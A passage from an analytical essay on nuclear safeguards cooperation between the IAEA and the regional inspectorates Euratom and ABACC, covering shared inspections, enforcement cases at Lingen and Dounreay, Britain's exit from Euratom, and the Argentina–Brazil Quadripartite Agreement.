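The two bodies also agreed to share laboratories, so that inspectors would take, transport and analyse fewer samples. They would cooperate on training and developing equipment, and use instruments in place of people where they could. At one mixed-oxide plant, where inspectors had been present continuously, they were to come four or five days a month once the equipment was in place. The two bodies were also discussing instruments that would measure every finished uranium fuel assembly with no inspector in the room.

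This sharing raised the question of whether the IAEA was handing over its job. In June 1992 Blix told the IAEA's Board that the agency's member states would accept a genuine partnership but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". He said the IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed, draw independent conclusions and meet its own safeguards goals. These conditions leave open whose inspectors must be in the plant. This matters for light-water reactors, where one inspector from either organisation can carry out a quarterly visit, so Euratom's inspector may be the only one there on some visits.

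### Relying on equipment that Euratom handles

A visit by a Euratom inspector alone stays within the limit Blix set only if the IAEA can trust what the inspector brings back, much of which is surveillance footage. In the scheme Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe, a Euratom inspector may install a sealed camera unit at the reactor and remove it at a later visit. Staff from both bodies then review the recording together in Luxembourg.

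Someone who wanted to hide the removal of fuel could defeat the camera in at least two ways. They could open the unit and alter the recording, or leave it sealed and run it in front of a different, undisturbed room. Tamper-indicating features show the IAEA whether anyone has opened the unit, and the units also carry devices that indicate where they were installed and removed. If both work, the IAEA doesn't have to take the Euratom inspector's word for where the camera was or whether anyone had interfered with it.

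Not all of the scheme's equipment was ready in 1995, when engineers were still developing the tamper-indicating device for one of the surveillance systems. The scheme also makes the IAEA dependent on the quality of the devices. If Euratom and the IAEA use the same jointly developed instrument, a weakness in its design affects the conclusions of both. The IAEA still examines the footage itself and could reject it, so the scheme is not delegation.

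### How much inspection it saved

The IAEA's effort in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200 by the time Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote. Their figures for individual plants show equally large cuts, though other things were also changing.

| Place | Before (person-days a year) | After | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-nuclear-weapon members | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | Two large plants had shut |
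| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | None mentioned |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 650 | 330 | Plant not fully operating |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 410 | 290 (in 1993) | Equipment expected to cut this to 150 |

The three single plants account for about 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved. The rest came from the two closures and from savings at other plants, which Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate. One of the three plants was not fully operating, and the other two saved about 505 person-days, or 28% of the total. The 60% fall is therefore an upper limit on what the new approach achieved by itself.

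The starting point of 3,000 person-days matters as much as the closures. It was high because two inspectorates had been doing the same work, so much of the saving came from removing duplication that the regional arrangement had created. Some of the other savings had little to do with Euratom, since cameras, unattended instruments and keeping visits to the number that the IAEA's criteria require reduce inspector-days in any country. The figures are good evidence that two inspectorates can stop duplicating each other's work, but much weaker evidence that the IAEA needs fewer inspectors in a region with its own inspectorate than in one without.

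The figures also measure inspection effort, not the chance of catching a cheat. When Thorstensen and Chitumbo call the new approach effective, they mean that the IAEA still carried out every activity in its criteria. They were describing their own department's reform, and no one can count diversions that inspectors missed. The IAEA used some of the saved effort in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, which needed safeguards for the first time. Plant operators also faced fewer interruptions and fewer conflicting demands.

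Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought other regions could adopt parts of the scheme, provided they had the technical means for the IAEA to keep drawing independent conclusions. That condition would be hard to meet without resources like Euratom's, which by then included over 30 years' experience, its own analytical laboratories, facilities for checking seals and reviewing surveillance, and staff who could prepare sampling plans and evaluate material balances.

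### What Euratom can do to a company

Euratom's most distinctive contribution may be its power to punish operators directly. Article 83 of the Euratom treaty gives the European Commission this power, which it used against operators in Germany and Britain in 1990 and 1992.

In the German case, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), staff at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel maker in Lingen, moved two containers on 8 May to take out one box of uranium pellets. They then forgot the pallet of containers, with three boxes still inside, beside a store of empty ones. Three days later another employee loaded the two containers onto a lorry with 72 empty ones bound for the parent company in Richland, in the United States. He saw the labels warning of radioactive material but assumed the containers were empty and changed the labels. About 147 kg of low-enriched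 uranium then flew from Luxembourg to Seattle as empty packaging.

A routine radiation check at Richland found it on 15 May, and the seals showed that nobody had removed anything. The company told Euratom the next day. The European Commission accepted that there had been no intent, but considered a warning too mild. It put the company under administration, for safeguards matters only, for four months, the longest period the treaty allows. The administrators could enter every office, read every document and give any instruction to the management. The treaty requires the state concerned to agree to their appointment, and the German government did so by letter on 15 August, the last day allowed, according to a follow-up decision by the European Commission (1990).

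Euratom can tailor its rules closely to a single plant. Companies normally had to announce exports in advance only above one "effective kilogram", a unit that for this kind of uranium multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. The three boxes held about 0.2 effective kilograms. The company had still broken the rules, because special provisions that the Commission had set for Lingen in 1985 required notice of smaller exports as well.

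The failure at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, was slower, and Euratom's inspectors noticed it themselves. In 1990 the UK Atomic Energy Authority started a plant there to recover uranium from scrap, ash and other residues. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) describes what followed. After an inventory in March 1991, inspectors told the operator that material was moving without anyone recording it. The operator modified the plant in August, but the unrecorded transfers continued. A second inventory, in November, showed an unacceptably large amount of material unaccounted for, and the operator stopped the plant within days.

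Inspectors spent the next two months looking for the cause. They found unmeasured uranium in tanks and solvent, material that the inventory had missed, underestimated weights and undeclared transfers to the waste plant. After workers washed out the plant and counted again, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The European Commission concluded that it had no evidence of diversion. It issued a warning, required reports before and after the plant restarted, and threatened a further sanction if the faults remained. Most of the discrepancy had come from bad bookkeeping, but the inspectors could establish this only because they had access to the plant and could press for a recount.

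Both cases were handled more openly than the missing uranium cargo of 1968, which the public did not learn about for almost nine years. The Community's official journal published the Lingen decision, with the weights and dates, less than three months after the flight. But neither case is a strong test of independence from governments, because the Commission was punishing careless operators whose governments had no reason to protect them, and at Lingen the parent company found the uranium. It is harder to predict how the Commission would act if a member government were behind a violation, and it is not reassuring that this government would have to consent to the administrators.

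### The Additional Protocol in the EU

Euratom's treaty gives it a narrower task than the IAEA now has. Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared. This works well for uranium in a company's accounts, but it does not direct anyone to search for a hidden plant, or for a workshop making enrichment equipment that has never held any uranium. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, the IAEA wanted access to look for such sites everywhere, including in countries with a trusted regional inspectorate.

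The EU accepted this. CORDIS's *EU confirms commitment to the strengthening of nuclear safeguards*, a notice from the Commission's research information service, records the start of talks on three separate protocols: one for the thirteen states without nuclear weapons then in the EU, one for France and one for Britain. The thirteen concluded theirs in 1998. It took effect on 30 April 2004 and applied the new access rights to them despite Euratom's record.

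Euratom probably helped its member states benefit from the new safeguards system once they were in it. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015), the IAEA and the Commission agreed in January 2010 to apply integrated safeguards in every non-nuclear-weapon EU state with significant nuclear activities. But states without a regional inspectorate can also qualify for integrated safeguards, so the resulting savings are not a reward for having Euratom.

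The EU has since come to advocate the protocol. Its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol the "current verification standard" under the NPT. Argentina and Brazil, the other countries with a regional inspectorate, have never accepted an Additional Protocol.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The 1973 agreement now covers 26 EU members, all except France. When a country joins the EU, it comes under this agreement, and any safeguards agreement of its own with the IAEA is suspended for as long as it remains a member. France has had its own agreement with Euratom and the IAEA since 1981. Euratom inspects French civil plants, but the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) keeps special procedures for places and materials that may also serve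 French defence.

In 2016, when Britain was still a member, Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who carried out 1,167 inspections and checked about 9,000 accounting declarations. They did about 60% of the inspections jointly with the IAEA and nearly 10% without advance notice. Euratom did the other 450 or more without the IAEA, many of them probably in France and Britain, where the IAEA had less to inspect. The joint inspections, about 700, are still a large number by the standards of the IAEA, which counted a little over 3,150 verification activities in the field worldwide in 2024, though it may count differently from Euratom.

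The New Partnership Approach is still in use. Euratom (2025) told the IAEA's General Conference that joint inspections and common instruments remain central to the cooperation. It also described work on the spent-fuel repository at Onkalo in Finland, which was due to begin operating in 2026. Nobody will be able to measure the fuel again once it is sealed in rock, so inspectors have to get their evidence beforehand. Euratom, the IAEA and the Finns have therefore been developing the safeguards alongside the plant itself. Euratom also runs its own laboratory at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, where it has made independent measurements for 25 years.

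The 2025 regulation, which replaced rules from 2005, makes this kind of early planning a general requirement for certain complex plants. Other changes include lighter reporting for small users and more electronic reporting (European Commission, 2025). Operators will move to the new rules gradually, with most of the old reporting forms remaining in use until October 2028, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator.

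The new rules show two limits on Euratom's independence. First, its member states must approve the Commission's regulations through the Council, where EU governments meet. Their ambassadors argued mainly about the level of inspections when they discussed the draft in June 2024, Pacheco (2024) reported for Euronews. The final text confines inspectors to what the safeguards chapter of the treaty requires. Second, material stays under IAEA safeguards until it meets the IAEA's criteria for release, so Euratom could not remove it from those safeguards by classifying it as waste. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) explains that it had to allow for this when defining nuclear waste.

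### Britain rebuilds what Euratom had done

Britain is the only country to have left Euratom. Euratom had inspected its civil plants since 1973, including plants that the IAEA rarely or never visited. In March 2017 the government gave notice that it would leave Euratom along with the EU, although the referendum question had not mentioned Euratom. Sudakovova (2019), in *BREXATOM*, lists what then had to be in place:

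- a computer system to track nuclear material, running in parallel with the European one before it took over;
- more inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the existing safety regulator, and the training to go with them;
- a new agreement with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the old one;
- nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries;
- the cameras, instruments and other safeguards equipment on British sites.

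The draft withdrawal agreement required a system as effective as Euratom's and with the same coverage. It also transferred Euratom's equipment in Britain to British ownership and required Britain to reimburse the EU under a set formula. The original deadline was March 2019, two years after the notice, but a transition period until the end of 2020 gave the regulator almost two more years.

Britain now has the continuing work of running its own safeguards. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, the regulator oversees 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small users such as universities. In 2025 it carried out 20 inspections and sent the IAEA over a thousand reports containing about half a million lines of data. Five years after taking over, it was still helping the IAEA to understand why those reports differ from the records at British sites.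 They differ because Britain's domestic rules and its IAEA agreement have different reporting requirements, and the figures shift when staff convert one format into the other. Comparing reports with site records is one of the main ways to detect a diversion, so even an innocent mismatch makes inspection harder.

Leaving Euratom also meant that a national inspectorate replaced a multinational one at most British civil plants. In 2025 the IAEA selected only four facilities, on two sites, and inspected them 31 times. The rest of the industry answered mainly to the British regulator.

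Britain could accept this because it is a nuclear-weapon state. As Sudakovova explains, the NPT does not oblige such states to accept safeguards. Britain's agreement with the IAEA is a voluntary offer, limited to the facilities Britain makes available and subject to exclusions for national security. If the new system had been late, Britain might have broken that agreement and put its nuclear trade at risk, but it would not have breached any safeguards duty under the NPT.

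A country without nuclear weapons would find leaving Euratom much harder, because it would need a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA in force from the day it left. Some of the later members might be able to revive the agreements that were suspended when they joined, but West Germany, Italy and the other founding members without nuclear weapons never had one. The IAEA would also have to verify every civil plant in the country without Euratom's inspections to take into account, and the ceilings it had agreed with Euratom would lapse. Britain's experience therefore shows fairly well what a departing state has to rebuild, but almost nothing about how much extra work the IAEA would have.

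## Argentina and Brazil: mutual inspection and the Quadripartite Agreement

Euratom developed within a wider project of European integration that included a common market and a court. Argentina and Brazil had neither when they began opening their nuclear plants to each other in the 1980s, and neither country had joined the NPT.

Argentina and Brazil had competed for prestige in South America for centuries, although Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, stresses that they were never mortal enemies. In the 1960s they worked together on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. They then quarrelled over plans for rival dams on the Paraná river, and neither let the treaty take effect on its own territory. During the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in both countries expanded their nuclear programmes without renouncing nuclear weapons.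 Each country had safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but these were of an older kind that covered only particular items, so a plant built with a country's own technology and fuel could stay outside them.

The dispute over the dams ended in 1979. The next year the two military presidents, Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. The agreement contained no promise to give up weapons, but it led the countries' technical experts to start meeting informally. Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. That year, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, and declared that both countries would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. A technical group then met every month, alternating between the two countries, to work out a shared system of accounts. Sonia Fernández Moreno, a director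 at ABACC, told Dunlap that trust began among the engineers and technicians and only later reached the politicians.

The presidents also opened their most sensitive plants to each other. According to a chronology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, a Brazilian delegation visited the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited the Brazilian centrifuge plant at Aramar in 1988. Enrichment plants are sensitive because the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for a bomb. A tour proves little about how much uranium a plant has produced or where it went, since visitors don't weigh anything or read the accounts. But after these visits each country knew where the other's plant was and roughly how it worked, so its engineers would know what to ask when inspections began.

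Those inspections resulted from a second declaration at Foz do Iguaçu, in November 1990. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the declaration created a common system for accounting and control of nuclear materials and began reciprocal inspections. It also opened negotiations with the IAEA on a joint safeguards agreement and committed both countries to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force. On 18 July 1991, at Guadalajara in Mexico, they signed a bilateral agreement that banned nuclear weapons in both countries and established ABACC to run the common system.

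The bilateral agreement addressed Argentina's and Brazil's worries about each other, but it did much less to reassure the United States and other outsiders, who feared that one or both might build a bomb. *30 years of ABACC*, a paper by Marzo, Maceiras and other ABACC officials, attributes the two countries' approach to the IAEA to a political decision to show the rest of the world that both programmes were peaceful. According to an anniversary article on latin-america.jp, they negotiated with the IAEA as a single delegation, which they had never done before with an international body.

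The bilateral agreement took effect on 12 December 1991, and the four parties signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna the next day. ABACC had therefore legally existed for about a day when its representative signed, whereas Euratom had been inspecting for more than a decade before it reached its own terms with the IAEA in 1973.

### How ABACC works

ABACC runs the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC). The basic rules are in an annex to the bilateral agreement, so the two countries would have to amend the treaty to change them. The detailed procedures are easier to update because ABACC's governing Commission approves them. A separate manual for each plant sets out which measures apply there.

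Each country appoints two of the Commission's four members, one from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority, so neither can outvote the other. The Secretariat, in Rio de Janeiro, does the daily work. One Argentine and one Brazilian official lead it, with five more staff from each country.

ABACC's inspectors have ordinary jobs at nuclear facilities in the two countries and are not ABACC employees. ABACC calls on them for particular missions after their national nuclear commission has recommended them. Argentines inspect in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina. Fernández told Dunlap that ABACC has an advantage over the IAEA because it can send people who work with similar equipment, while IAEA inspectors may not know a given technology in detail.

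An inspection starts in Rio, where ABACC's accounting staff give the inspectors the plant's last verified inventory, the changes since then and the working papers for checking the records. The inspectors also agree on a sampling plan and collect their seals, flasks and instruments. At the plant, they compare the operator's records with the reports, and count and identify items. They weigh some items, measure others with radiation detectors, take samples, and check the operator's measuring equipment and ABACC's seals and cameras. They then write a report with their conclusions and any discrepancies they could not resolve. The report has to be thorough because the inspectors soon return to their regular jobs and other people have to follow it up.

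Staff in Rio evaluate the report again and notify the national safeguards authority of the result. Both countries have kept these authorities, so ABACC adds a layer above them. A discrepancy that nobody can explain may become an "anomaly", which the Secretariat reports to the Commission. The Commission informs the country concerned, which must correct any breach of the agreement. ABACC works through governments at this stage, whereas Euratom can place a company under administration.

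Marzo and colleagues list 75 facilities and other locations under ABACC's control at the end of June 2021, a few of them still under construction.

| Type of facility | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 9 | 2 |
| Uranium enrichment | 2 | 3 |
| Power reactors | 5 | 3 |
| Research reactors and similar units | 6 | 7 |
| Research laboratories, stores and others | 28 | 10 |
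| Total | 50 | 25 |

Argentina has 50 sites, twice as many as Brazil, but 28 of them are laboratories, storage facilities and similar sites. Dunlap, writing in May 2022, counts one more in each country, for a total of 77. ABACC gives particular attention to Brazil's centrifuge plants and to Argentina's natural-uranium reactors and its conversion and fuel plants.

In 2020, despite the pandemic, ABACC carried out 114 inspections and another 70 visits to verify the design of plants. Its inspectors made 650 measurements with radiation instruments and 177 weighings. They took 34 samples of nuclear material and 38 swipes, which are cloths rubbed on surfaces to pick up uranium particles. They applied 805 seals, and ABACC had 34 cameras in use. This work took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and follow-up. The IAEA's person-days count only days with access to a plant, so the two measures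 are not comparable. ABACC has carried out more than 3,200 inspections in 30 years, or a little over 100 a year. Euratom carried out about ten times that yearly average in 2016.

ABACC's budget, which the two countries fund equally, is about $5 million a year, or roughly $65,000 for each of Dunlap's 77 sites. ABACC cannot afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in the two countries, and a Brazilian sample may go to an Argentine laboratory. Its staff has stayed the same size while the uranium it has to account for has tripled and the plutonium has grown fivefold.

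ABACC relies partly on sharing equipment and methods with the IAEA. The two have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for using instruments jointly. They have arrangements for unannounced inspections and swipe sampling at enrichment plants, and they carry out random inspections at short notice at two fuel fabrication plants. These methods resemble those that Euratom and the IAEA adopted in 1992. ABACC and the IAEA must each still reach their own conclusions, which ABACC's officials regard as compatible with sharing equipment and procedures.

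### What the Quadripartite Agreement covers

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), the formal text of the Quadripartite Agreement, follows the 1973 Euratom agreement so closely that most of the differences are probably deliberate. The largest difference is the legal basis. The 1973 agreement implements Article III of the NPT, but neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the NPT, so the 1991 agreement relies on the IAEA's general power to make safeguards agreements with its members. Its preamble does not mention the NPT and records that the two states "voluntarily requested" the IAEA to apply safeguards.

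In Article 1 of the Quadripartite Agreement, Argentina and Brazil accept safeguards on all nuclear material in "all nuclear activities" on their territories or under their control. The 1973 Euratom agreement, like the NPT, uses the phrase "all peaceful nuclear activities". Inspections have the same purpose under both agreements, but omitting "peaceful" makes the Quadripartite Agreement broader on paper. Article 13 therefore provides special procedures for submarine fuel, whereas the Euratom agreement allows safeguards on such fuel to stop.

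Article 2 divides the work as the 1973 agreement does, with ABACC in Euratom's place, and it keeps the IAEA's duty to make its own measurements and observations. The IAEA must also take "due account of the technical effectiveness" of the common system. The word "technical", which is not in the Euratom text, suggests that credit should depend on the quality of ABACC's measurements and accounts. It would be harder to justify credit on the grounds that Argentina and Brazil are rivals and will therefore keep each other honest.

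### Where the IAEA gained on the Euratom terms

As with Euratom, a protocol with the same legal force as the agreement sets out how the two inspectorates cooperate. Most of its differences from the IAEA's 1973 protocol with Euratom favour the IAEA. In the table, "P" marks an article of the protocol.

| Subject | Euratom, 1973 | Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Avoid unnecessary duplication (P1) | Each body reaches its own conclusions; they also avoid duplication (P1) | IAEA |
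| Method of inspection | IAEA observes Euratom's inspectors where that is enough (P14) | The two work jointly where feasible (P1) | IAEA |
| Timetable | Euratom sets it in cooperation with the IAEA (P15) | The two set it together (P14) | IAEA |
| Plant design information | The two examine it jointly and agree the results (P3) | Each examines it (P4) | IAEA |
| Inspection effort | Agreed estimate is the "actual maximum" (P13) | Agreed estimate is the "actual" effort (P13) | IAEA, slightly |
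| Technical procedures | The two agree them in advance (P18) | They must be compatible with the IAEA's (P15) | IAEA |
| Extra checks on inventories | The two must discuss and agree them first (P23) | No such condition (P18) | IAEA |
| Inspection records | Working papers for visits the IAEA attends, reports for the rest (P21) | Reports for all ABACC inspections (P16) | ABACC, slightly |
| Equal treatment | No clause | No less favourable than comparable systems (P2) | ABACC and the two states |
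| Liaison Committee | Euratom and the IAEA (P25) | ABACC, the IAEA and both governments (P19) | The two governments |

The changes to the first two items matter most. The 1991 protocol drops the rule that the IAEA should normally work by watching the regional inspectors. Its first principle is "the need for ABACC and the Agency each to reach its own independent conclusions", and all the detailed arrangements have to serve that principle. The IAEA had this commitment in writing six months before Hans Blix set the same condition for its partnership with Euratom.

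The new wording on the timetable also helped avoid the surplus visits that IAEA inspectors had apparently made in Europe by following Euratom's schedule. In South America, ABACC and the IAEA plan visits together and have to consider the IAEA's other work in the region. That probably saves travel as well as inspection days, since most IAEA inspectors have to cross an ocean to get there.

Article 13 of the protocol gives the IAEA a smaller gain. Suppose the IAEA and ABACC estimate that a fuel plant needs 60 person-days of IAEA inspection a year. Under the Euratom wording, the regional body could refuse a 61st day in normal conditions by pointing to the word "maximum". Article 13 omits that word, but ABACC could still argue that an estimate of the "actual" effort means 60 days and no more, so the practical difference may be slight.

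The estimate depends on the same five conditions as Euratom's, including that ABACC carries out the inspection effort it promised for that plant. That condition is a real constraint for an organisation with a budget of $5 million a year. If Argentina and Brazil cut ABACC's funds and its inspectors made fewer visits, the IAEA would no longer have to keep to the 60 days.

ABACC must send the IAEA its report on every inspection it performs under the agreement, whether or not IAEA inspectors were present. These reports include unresolved discrepancies as well as conclusions, so the two governments could not easily settle a suspicious shortage between themselves in the Commission, since the IAEA would have received the report that recorded it. The Euratom protocol also gives the IAEA the raw notes and figures from inspections that IAEA staff attend. In South America, IAEA inspectors can make their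 own notes at joint inspections, but when ABACC inspects separately, the IAEA receives the report and has no stated right to the figures behind it.

### The equal-treatment clause

Article 2 of the protocol was the main gain for Argentina and Brazil. It requires the IAEA to treat them and ABACC no less favourably than it treats states and regional systems "with a level of functional independence and technical effectiveness comparable to that of ABACC". Japan had obtained a similar assurance in the 1970s so that it would not be treated less favourably than Euratom.

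The clause entitles ABACC to the same treatment as Euratom only if ABACC can show that the two bodies are comparable in independence and effectiveness. Suppose the IAEA lets a Euratom inspector carry out a quarterly reactor visit alone and uses the results, and ABACC asks for the same arrangement. The IAEA could object that Euratom has its own laboratories and permanent inspectors and can punish companies, while ABACC borrows its inspectors from the industry it inspects. ABACC could reply that none of this affects the quality of a reading from a sealed camera. The protocol does not define "comparable". If they could not agree, either side could take the dispute to a five-member arbitration panel, whose decision would bind both.

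So the clause gives ABACC a way to claim future concessions, but it also obliges ABACC to keep up with the bodies it compares itself to. If the IAEA gave Euratom lighter inspection because of better instruments, ABACC would need equally good instruments to make a strong case for the same treatment.

### ABACC's weaker standing

Several clauses give ABACC less independence from its members than Euratom has. Under Article 19 of the 1991 protocol, Argentina and Brazil sit with ABACC on the Liaison Committee that reviews its cooperation with the IAEA. Euratom's equivalent committee has no government representatives. Argentina and Brazil also help draw up the detailed arrangements for their plants, whereas Euratom negotiates these arrangements for its members.

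The committee otherwise has much the same powers as its European counterpart. It can propose changes but not impose them, and a government could not use its seat on the committee to delay urgent action by the IAEA's Board.

When the Board finds that it cannot verify that no one has diverted material, the 1973 agreement requires it to give Euratom or the state concerned every reasonable chance to offer reassurance. The 1991 agreement gives that chance only to the state. This makes sense because Euratom can issue orders to companies itself, which gives its assurances some independent weight, whereas ABACC depends on the government under suspicion to fix a problem.

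The IAEA probably got better terms in 1991 than it had from Euratom because it had spent fourteen years learning what was wrong with the Euratom terms, and because ABACC had no inspection record to bargain with. Argentina and Brazil could have left the talks, as Euratom's members could when they held back ratification of the NPT. But they had approached the IAEA because they wanted the world to believe them, and weak IAEA inspection would not have achieved that.

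### Tlatelolco moves special inspections to the IAEA

Latin America already had a regional nuclear body before ABACC. The Treaty of Tlatelolco had created OPANAL, the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, to oversee the ban on nuclear weapons. Article 13 required each member to make a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Article 16 originally let OPANAL's Council, as well as the IAEA, carry out special inspections, which go beyond routine visits and have to be requested. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could ask the Council for one and give its reasons.

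In August 1992, the treaty's members changed Article 16 so that only the IAEA may carry out special inspections. A member can still bring a suspicion to OPANAL, whose Council may then ask the IAEA to act under its safeguards agreement with the state concerned. OPANAL's Secretary-General asks the IAEA for the results and passes them to the Council.

Argentina and Brazil were among the states that proposed the change, within a year or so of founding ABACC. They were willing to have each other's engineers in their plants for ABACC's visits, which are routine and reciprocal and so imply no suspicion. For inspections prompted by an accusation, they apparently preferred the IAEA to a regional council. That preference is understandable, since OPANAL had no standing corps of inspectors. A team assembled by a council of neighbouring governments in the middle of a dispute would have struggled to look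 impartial, and it might have taken industrial secrets. The IAEA had trained inspectors, confidentiality rules and a Board with members from every region.

Argentina and Brazil used their own inspectorate, ABACC, for regular checks and gave the most contentious ones to the IAEA. This weakens the idea that regional inspection simply suits neighbours better because they understand each other.

The amendment helped clear the way for both countries to join the treaty fully. Under its original rules, the treaty would take effect for a state only after every eligible country had ratified it, unless the state waived this condition. Argentina ratified the treaty and waived the condition on 18 January 1994, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Quadripartite Agreement took effect on 4 March, and Brazil waived the treaty's condition in May.

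### How the NPT duty was met in advance

Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty required each to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Both already had one, the Quadripartite Agreement, which covered at least as much material as the NPT required. The only question was whether an agreement based on a bilateral treaty could meet the NPT requirement. On 15 June 1995, the IAEA's Board authorised its staff to confirm, by exchanging letters with the states, that the Quadripartite Agreement met the safeguards requirements of both the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

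| Step | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Quadripartite Agreement takes effect | 4 March 1994 | 4 March 1994 |
| Joins the NPT | February 1995 | 1998 |
| IAEA proposes the terms | 6 November 1995 | 31 May 1999 |
| Government accepts | 23 January 1997 | 30 July 1999 |
| Board approves; letters take effect | 18 March 1997 | 20 September 1999 |

According to the NRC, the Board made its finding before Argentina joined the NPT, so Argentina would have known in advance that its agreement would count. The IAEA's letters date the formal decision to four months after Argentina joined, though the Board may have signalled its view earlier.

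The IAEA's *An Agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Argentine Republic* (1997) states that the Quadripartite Agreement satisfies Argentina's safeguards duty under both the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the NPT, and that its safeguards also apply in connection with both treaties. The Quadripartite Agreement remains in force as long as Argentina belongs to the bilateral agreement, the Treaty of Tlatelolco or the NPT. The IAEA's *An agreement by exchange of letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil* (2000) sets the same terms for Brazil. An earlier exchange, the IAEA's *Agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1997), was made in June 1997, before Brazil joined the NPT. It covers only the Treaty of Tlatelolco and lasts only as long as Brazil belongs to that treaty.

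The third point corrected a serious weakness. Under Article 26, the Quadripartite Agreement stays in force only while the two states belong to their bilateral agreement. If that agreement had collapsed in 1996, for example after a change of government, the IAEA could have lost its legal basis for inspection when outsiders most wanted it. Under the letters, a state that leaves the bilateral agreement remains under IAEA safeguards unless it also leaves both treaties.

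The letters do not specify who would do ABACC's work in that event. Under the protocol, ABACC collects the reports, keeps the central accounts and sends the monthly figures to the IAEA. Both countries have kept their national safeguards authorities, which could presumably take over. That would be an easier start than Britain had when it left Euratom, because Euratom had dealt directly with British operators. But the IAEA assumes ABACC's inspections when it estimates the effort needed, so without them it would have to plan more of its own.

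On a strict reading of Article III(4) of the NPT, Argentina had eighteen months from February 1995 to bring the required agreement into force, and its letters took effect about seven months after that deadline. The delay did not interrupt inspections, because the IAEA had been inspecting Argentina's plants since 1994. If the IAEA had insisted on a new agreement, it would have negotiated for months or years to obtain rights it mostly had already.

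The Board, however, recognised an agreement to which the IAEA was a party and under which its inspectors were already taking measurements, so the letters do not show the IAEA accepting a regional scheme in place of its own. If Argentina and Brazil had joined the NPT with only their July 1991 agreement and ABACC's reports, the treaty would have required them to negotiate with the IAEA like any other non-nuclear-weapon state.

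### Suspicion and shared interest

The case for cross-inspection is that each country has a strong motive to catch the other cheating. Argentina would be among the countries most threatened by a secret Brazilian bomb, and Brazil among those most threatened by an Argentine one. An Argentine engineer inspecting a Brazilian centrifuge plant therefore has a reason to look hard, and also knows enough to notice something odd. An IAEA inspector from a distant country may lack either the motive or the knowledge. A national office checking its own country's plants has the knowledge but lacks the motive to look as hard.

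ABACC's directors, by contrast, say that the two countries needed mutual confidence, compatible technical systems and a willingness to accept strict inspection before they could create the agency. The sequence of events supports them, since the presidents' declarations and the tours of enrichment plants came before the first reciprocal inspections. Suspicion was already falling when ABACC began, and three decades of clean results have presumably reduced it further. If an inspectorate's rigour depended on suspicion, it would probably become less rigorous as its success reduced that suspicion.

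However, the argument from motive does not strictly require distrust. A company's accountants check expense claims even from colleagues they like, because they would bear some of the loss if a claim were false. Similarly, Argentina can be on good terms with Brazil and still want to know that Brazil's plutonium is where it should be. The harder problem is that the inspectors and their governments may not want to learn that material is missing.

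They might not, for several reasons. ABACC's inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear industries, on the recommendation of the national nuclear commissions. An Argentine inspector who raises problems at a Brazilian plant knows that a Brazilian may soon inspect the plant where he works. That could encourage both sides to be thorough, or to go easy on each other. Each government pays half the budget, and each would suffer if a scandal discredited ABACC. Their nuclear programmes are also similar, and both include uranium enrichment, so they share an interest in resisting outside demands for more access. If Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over access to a centrifuge hall, for example, Argentina's own enrichment plant would give it a reason to side with Brazil.

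Having only two members makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner government has a 30% chance of keeping quiet about a violation it discovers. In ABACC, where each country has one partner, the chance that nobody objects is also 30%. If Euratom's six original members had decided independently, the chance that all five of a violator's partners kept quiet would have been 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. That figure is much too low, because governments don't decide independently, and Euratom's members gave way together when France wanted an exemption. Even so, a violator in Euratom would have had five partners who might object, compared with one in ABACC.

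The two countries' interests also differ. Soares, Januário and Valdivieso (2020), in *La cooperacíon nuclear Argentino Brasileña*, argue that Brazil has always wanted nuclear cooperation with Argentina but has hesitated over how far to commit itself. They attribute this hesitation to a policy of power and sovereignty shared by successive Brazilian governments, and conclude that the policy has limited a strategic nuclear partnership. This makes outright collusion less likely, because two governments that won't combine their nuclear strategies would probably find it hard to run a secret weapons programme together. It is weaker evidence against ordinary leniency, which needs no joint plan.

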